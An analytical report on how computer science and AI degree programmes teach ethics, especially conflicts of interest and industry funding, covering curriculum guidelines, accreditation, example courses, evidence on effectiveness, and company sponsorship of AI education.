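The best-known guidelines for computer science degrees come from three professional bodies: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The current version, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), divides the subject into 17 areas, one of which is "Society, Ethics, and the Profession", and marks the topics that every graduate must know as "CS Core". Universities don't have to follow the guidelines, though many use them to plan their degrees.

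An earlier version, *Body of Knowledge*, gave the ethics area 18 of about 270 core hours, or 7 percent, compared with 12 hours for AI and 55 for mathematics.

Twelve of the other 16 areas also have their own ethics unit. *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024), the outline of a conference session, had said all 16 would have one, but mathematics, networking, parallel computing and software engineering do not. These units don't necessarily add teaching time. In human-computer interaction, for example, the unit uses hours already set aside for ethics. A model course on interactive graphics spends a total of three of its 33 hours on professional ethics, diversity and accessibility.

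ACM's (2024) core topics in professional ethics include codes of conduct, liability for faulty software, how to report misconduct, whether a product should be built at all, plagiarism, and authorship. Conflicts of interest and company funding of research are missing from this list and from ACM's *SEP CS Core*, which appears to be an earlier draft of the core topics for the whole ethics area. Whistleblowing, the principles of research on human subjects, and monopolies come up only in the material for students who go deeper, so a student can cover the whole core without discussing how much of the field a few companies control.

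A teacher could still raise the subject when teaching the codes of conduct, which are part of the core curriculum. Under ACM's code, computing professionals should be open about real or perceived conflicts of interest.

Computing ethics courses may overlook conflicts of interest because their focus has changed. ACM's *Ethics in CS Education* describes a shift from professional codes towards computing's effects on people and the environment. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) wanted AI teachers to cover the behaviour of machines as well as the conduct of the engineers who build them. Their paper begins with five problems that students can study without asking who paid for the research: how AI should behave, what to do if jobs run short, whether machines may kill, superintelligence, and how people should treat machines.

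Accreditation puts more pressure on departments than guidelines do, because a degree can lose it. ABET, the main American accreditor of computing degrees, requires that graduates can "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". Students must also study how computing affects individuals, organisations and society. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* contains nothing on conflicts of interest or company funding, and departments decide for themselves which courses cover the required topics. ABET also expects departments to involve groups with an interest in the degree when they review its aims. These groups often include employers, which gives companies a regular say in those aims.

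ABET is adding criteria for AI degrees, with "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics. Its computing commission approved the criteria in July 2026, and a final vote was due on 6 November, according to CSAB (2026), the society leading this work. If the criteria passed, they will take effect in autumn 2027.

Another proposal could matter more for teaching about industry influence. CSAB (2026) announced in a separate notice that the commission wants to define "professional responsibilities", a phrase already in the criteria for every computing degree. The proposal is open for comment for a year before a decision in autumn 2027. Anyone who wants computing degrees to teach about conflicts of interest could check whether the definition covers them and object if it doesn't.

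The NSF requires universities to train everyone its grants support to do research, including undergraduates, in the responsible conduct of research. Since May 2024 the requirement has also applied to professors and other senior staff named on proposals, according to a 2025 summary by the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), *National Science Foundation (NSF) Implementation of the American Competes Act Requirements*. The underlying law, *Responsible conduct of research* in the U.S. Code, requires the training to cover mentoring, threats to research security, and federal requirements on export control, disclosure and reporting.

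"Disclosure" here probably means telling the government about other funding and foreign links, since it appears next to export control. A university could use the same session to explain what authors should tell their readers, but the list doesn't require it.

A separate NSF rule does cover conflicts of interest. People who design, conduct or report NSF-funded research must disclose significant financial interests to their university, as *New NSF Requirements Related to Research Integrity* explains. But the rule doesn't teach students how to judge a conflict, and it doesn't require disclosure in the published paper. The training rule also misses some of the students who most need such teaching. It doesn't cover doctoral students funded entirely by a company fellowship, unless the university decides to train everyone.

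### Lessons inside courses, a separate course, or years of practice

Harvard has the best-known programme of *embedded ethics*, short ethics lessons within technical courses. Barbara Grosz and colleagues described it in *Communications of the ACM* in 2019. A philosopher and the course's professor pick an ethical question that arises from the technical material. The philosopher then teaches a class on it, usually one per course, and students do a short assignment.

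This design reaches everybody who takes the technical course, including students who would never choose an ethics class, and it presents ethics as part of the job. But each lesson has to suit its course. Students in a class on testing AI models could easily discuss who paid for a comparison between two products. The terms of a grant or a professor's second job are harder to fit in, so embedded lessons might leave them out.

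In 2018, the University of Paris-Saclay introduced a separate online ethics course for doctoral students in computer science, after a 2016 French decree required doctoral schools to teach research integrity and ethics. *"Teaching" information ethics, or co-constructing shared values and practices?* (Baudel, 2022) reports that about 2,000 students had taken it. Thomas Baudel, who designed the course, works for IBM and sat on the doctoral school's council as an outside member.

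Some professors objected that good working conditions and good examples do more for integrity than lessons. Others thought a course would be useless without cases from the students' own fields. Baudel estimated that six hours of small classes for a school of 800 students, plus marking, would require several full-time teaching posts. In groups of 20, the classes alone would take 240 teaching hours. The university settled for written chapters and about 100 multiple-choice questions. Students who get fewer than 75 percent right can explain the reasoning behind their wrong answers, discuss it with others and then receive full marks for those questions, whatever they conclude.

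The opening chapter comes closest to discussing industry influence. It covers confidentiality agreements and contracts between several parties, and students are tested on reading a contract, a useful skill for anyone about to accept company money or data. Later chapters list independence as a principle of research ethics and include guidance for researchers to give enough context for others to judge possible bias. No chapter is devoted to research funding.

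*Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctoral centre for health data science at the University of Oxford that spreads its ethics teaching over a longer period. Students take three lecture courses, on data law, current problems in data ethics, and responsible research. In their first year they also complete two group data challenges and two individual projects, and assess the ethical impact of each. Halfway through the second year they present an ethics assessment of their planned doctoral research to their supervisors and classmates.

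Students at this stage may still be able to change the terms of their funding, so the assessment could also cover who pays, who controls the data, and who can delay publication. Yuan and colleagues mention conflicts of interest only when discussing companies' own ethics committees, not as something students should look for in their own work.

### One class at Oxford

Yuan and colleagues describe a class from the lecture course on current problems in data ethics. It went roughly as follows:

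1. The teachers introduced the debate about digital tools in healthcare.
2. Students looked back at a data challenge they had recently finished. They debated how it had changed their assumptions about research and what ethical questions it had raised.
3. They received two case studies, adapted from problems in real research projects, and imagined themselves as the researchers.
4. They took each problem apart, pointed out their own assumptions and looked for weaknesses in them. They didn't have to agree on a solution.

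In the second step, students have to examine work they have just done, as well as discuss other people's mistakes. This step would also suit a lesson on funding. If a company had supplied the data for the challenge, students could ask what it had left out, and whether they would have felt free to publish a result it disliked. The exercise has no agreed answer, which also suits the subject, since reasonable people disagree about which company money to accept.

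Two second-year students, the paper's joint first authors, reflect on what they learned. One reflection uses GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to show that even a routine choice of tool has ethical risks. A researcher might accidentally publish a password there and expose patients' data. Microsoft owns GitHub, but the reflection doesn't discuss the implications of research depending on one company's service. The students noticed problems of harm, privacy and consent, which the centre's teaching had emphasised.

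### What courses cover and who teaches them

*What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), by Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard, is the best-known survey of course content. It examined 115 syllabuses from university courses on technology ethics. The most common subjects included law and policy, privacy, philosophy, inequality, and algorithms. Business and research ethics appeared less often, and neither heading shows whether students discussed who funds research. A class on business might cover how Facebook makes money from advertising without mentioning its grants to academics.

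The syllabuses came largely from a list to which teachers could add their own courses, so the sample leans towards teachers keen on the subject. It also consists of whole courses on ethics. Short ethics lessons inside technical courses have less time, so they seem even less likely to cover research funding.

What students learn also depends on the department. In *Get out of the BAG!* (2022), Javed and colleagues used software to sort the contents of 166 courses with AI ethics material. They found that courses tended to focus on building, assessing or governing AI, and that the emphasis varied with the teachers' discipline. Industry influence on research could fit under any of these headings, which may be one reason it has no obvious place in the curriculum.

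In *You Can't Sit With Us* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Morgan Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei reviewed AI ethics syllabuses and writing about computing education, and criticised who gets to teach the subject. They argue that computing departments reduce ethics to a form that suits computational thinking and give too little weight to the humanities and social sciences. They think this creates a myth of technologists as "ethical unicorns" who can handle everything themselves.

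This criticism applies strongly to industry influence. Historians worked out how tobacco companies used research grants, and social scientists have the methods to study how a sponsor changes a field. A computer scientist who teaches the subject alone may know a lot about grants from experience but very little about this research. An outside teacher may know the research but lack the experience, and students may not take seriously someone who has never needed 1,000 chips for an experiment. At Harvard, a philosopher and a computer scientist plan the class together, which addresses part of the problem.

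Finding teachers of any kind may be difficult. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and some companies, held 32 online discussions with 202 experts on AI education. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025), the report on those discussions, calls it essential to embed ethics throughout AI teaching. It also cites an earlier survey answered by 56 large computing departments. About 95 percent of them named a lack of teachers as the main obstacle to offering more AI courses, and 60 percent did not require an AI course for their general computing degree. In departments without that requirement, a lesson in the AI course would miss many computing students. That matters less if the aim is to reach future AI researchers, who would presumably take the course anyway.

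Six of the 64 people who discussed what an AI degree should contain came from industry, a modest share. Employers know things about AI work that professors may not, but they have less reason to suggest a class on the risks of their own funding.

### What students take away

Studies of embedded lessons are mostly encouraging, but they measure students' attitudes. In 2022, Diane Horton and colleagues found that students at the University of Toronto reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in dealing with it after such lessons. In 2023, Matthew Kopec and colleagues found that a similar programme at Northeastern University had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes, and that students felt better prepared for ethical problems at work. Northeastern has no doctoral programme in philosophy to supply teachers, so a university doesn't need Harvard's resources to use this design.

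Confidence is a doubtful measure of success, though, because students who learn how subtle conflicts of interest can be might reasonably feel less sure of spotting them. The Turkish course on drug marketing may have made its students overconfident.

Surveys can also leave out the least satisfied students. After the first session of the Paris-Saclay course, 70 of its 98 students answered a questionnaire. Almost two-thirds of respondents rated what they had learned at seven or more, and 11 percent doubted that every doctoral student in the field needed to know the material. If the 28 students who didn't reply would all have given lower ratings, the share of satisfied students would drop below half.

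Baudel also estimates that between 5 and 10 percent of students in the research integrity course cheated, and a few admitted to sharing quiz answers. This suggests that students can pass compulsory quizzes and be certified without learning anything, and that an exercise such as writing a disclosure for their own project would be a better test because it is harder to copy.

Baudel's model was the yearly ethics training that companies give their staff, in which employees choose how to respond to an awkward request from a manager or customer. Baudel says this training has proven results but gives no figures. Its frequent repetition may still be worth copying, because doctoral students encounter different kinds of company involvement at different stages.

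Researchers have studied training in research integrity for longer than they have studied ethics courses in computing. Ana Marušić and colleagues reviewed 31 studies with 9,571 participants for Cochrane in 2016. They concluded that the effect of such training on misconduct was uncertain because the evidence was of very low quality. Practical exercises, especially with software that finds copied text, may reduce plagiarism, but the evidence for this was also weak.

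In that exception, students learned a specific task and knew that somebody could check their work. Practice in writing disclosures could work the same way if editors could check them against open funding records.

The best evidence that an ethics class can change behavior comes from outside computing. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. In a later study, they compared students who had discussed meat with others who had received no such teaching.

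The table shows how many purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, included meat:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, students who discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| First study, students who discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| Later study, students who discussed meat | 51% | 42% |

In the later study, the comparison group's meat purchases stayed about the same. The changes were substantial for less than an hour of discussion and some reading. The receipts are also much better evidence than a questionnaire, because students weren't describing their own behaviour. However, the receipts covered only students whose payments the researchers could trace, and they don't show whether the change lasted for years.

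The experiments show that ethics classes can affect conduct, but not that a class would affect how AI researchers deal with companies. A student loses nothing by skipping a burger and faces the same choice again the next day, but may have only one chance to accept or refuse a doctoral grant, and refusing could mean giving up the degree. Disclosure is more like the choice about the burger, since it takes little effort and comes up with every paper. If teaching changes anything, it will probably change what researchers disclose before it changes which funding they accept.

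Copying the class would also be a problem, because the reading in the later study, James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", takes a side. A compulsory course on industry influence that also took a side would confirm the suspicion that it was political. Nobody knows whether a more balanced lesson would have changed what students bought.

### Who pays for the teaching

Companies' involvement in teaching ranges from an employee's time to contracts worth millions, and it can be hard to judge. Baudel, an employee of IBM, designed a compulsory ethics course for thousands of doctoral students, and IBM is one of the 14 companies in the Abdallas' audit of professors. Baudel openly says that part of the reason for the course was IBM's wish to hire people who are ready for ethical problems. But the course teaches students to read contracts, which protects them from careless or unfair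 terms, including those set by companies. The university also needed a course, and someone in industry proposed this one.

Larger arrangements differ in who pays whom:

| Arrangement | Money | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy for AI Instruction | $23 million | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic | A teachers' union |
| ChatGPT at California State University | About $17 million for 18 months | The university | OpenAI |
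| AI initiative at Bowdoin College | $50 million | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The college |
| Responsible AI research at the University of Michigan | More than $500,000 in resources | Microsoft | A data science institute |

The American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big US teachers' unions, announced its academy in July 2025. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million (including $2 million in technical resources), and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aimed to train 400,000 schoolteachers in five years. The pledges come to less than $60 per teacher, so most of them can't be getting much more than a short course.

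The union's president, Randi Weingarten, compared the academy to the training centres that the carpenters' union runs with industry partners. Teachers need to understand tools that their pupils already use, schools have little money for training, and a union is better placed than a single school to bargain with three large companies. Having three rival sponsors also makes it harder for any one to dominate. But all three benefit if teachers come to see chatbots as a normal part of lessons, so competition between them doesn't ensure that teachers hear the case for using AI less. A good test of the academy would be whether its courses explain what its sponsors hope to gain.

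In an agreement announced in February 2025, California State University bought access to an education version of ChatGPT from OpenAI for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. It pays about $1.80 per person per month, compared with $20 for an ordinary subscription. The university argued that everyone should have the same access, whether or not they could afford it. This is a strong argument because many of its students come from poorer families and would otherwise compete for jobs with graduates who had used better tools.

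Critics asked why California State University was spending money on a chatbot when it was short of funds. In January 2025 its Sonoma State campus had announced plans to close several departments, including philosophy. Cancelling the chatbot contract would not have saved those departments, because the cuts were far larger than the campus's share of the cost. But philosophers teach ethics in Harvard's programme, so a university that loses its philosophers will find such a programme harder to copy.

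The low price is also a form of influence. OpenAI gets half a million potential users at an age when people form working habits, and the university has a reason to want the product to succeed. The deal doesn't prevent professors from criticising OpenAI in class, but it could make the university slower to publish an evaluation that found students learned less with ChatGPT.

The Bowdoin gift funds research and teaching on AI's effects, which is much closer to funding an ethics course than providing software is. USC's *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (2025) treats the gift as part of a wave of corporate funding, but the money came from Hastings, a Bowdoin alumnus, not from Netflix. Bowdoin's president, Safa Zaki, says educators have a "moral imperative" to confront questions such as AI's use of power and its effect on inequality. A small college could hardly hire a group of new professors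 for this work without a large donation.

Two months after the gift, in May 2025, Hastings joined Anthropic's board. There is no sign that this affected anything at Bowdoin. But because the gift was personal and not a company grant, a count of company funding would miss the connection, and a disclosure written on the day of the gift would soon have been out of date. Professors hired with the money could mention it when they teach about AI companies, as they would mention a grant.

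Microsoft's support at Michigan went to research on responsible AI and not directly to teaching, though such research often ends up in courses. USC also cites the funding effect in drug studies and a 2024 literature review that reported doubts about whether companies' actions match their statements on ethical AI. Neither shows that company money changes what students learn. Unlike a sponsored trial, a course mostly consists of choices about what to include and doesn't produce a result that can be compared with others.

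Universities have some protection against interference in research. Berkeley's computing division has disclosure rules for conflicts of interest, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says its research is independent of its funders. USC found no standard procedure for checking whether a company's money has affected a curriculum. Hani Morgan of the University of Southern Mississippi recommends more independent funding and stronger disclosure. These would help, although students rarely see the agreements behind their courses. A department could name any sponsor on the syllabus and state whether the sponsor approved the content.

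Researchers could then test whether funding affects teaching. They would collect syllabuses from sponsored and unsponsored AI courses in similar departments, and count how often each course assigned work critical of the sponsoring companies. They would also need syllabuses from before the funding began, to check whether the courses already differed.
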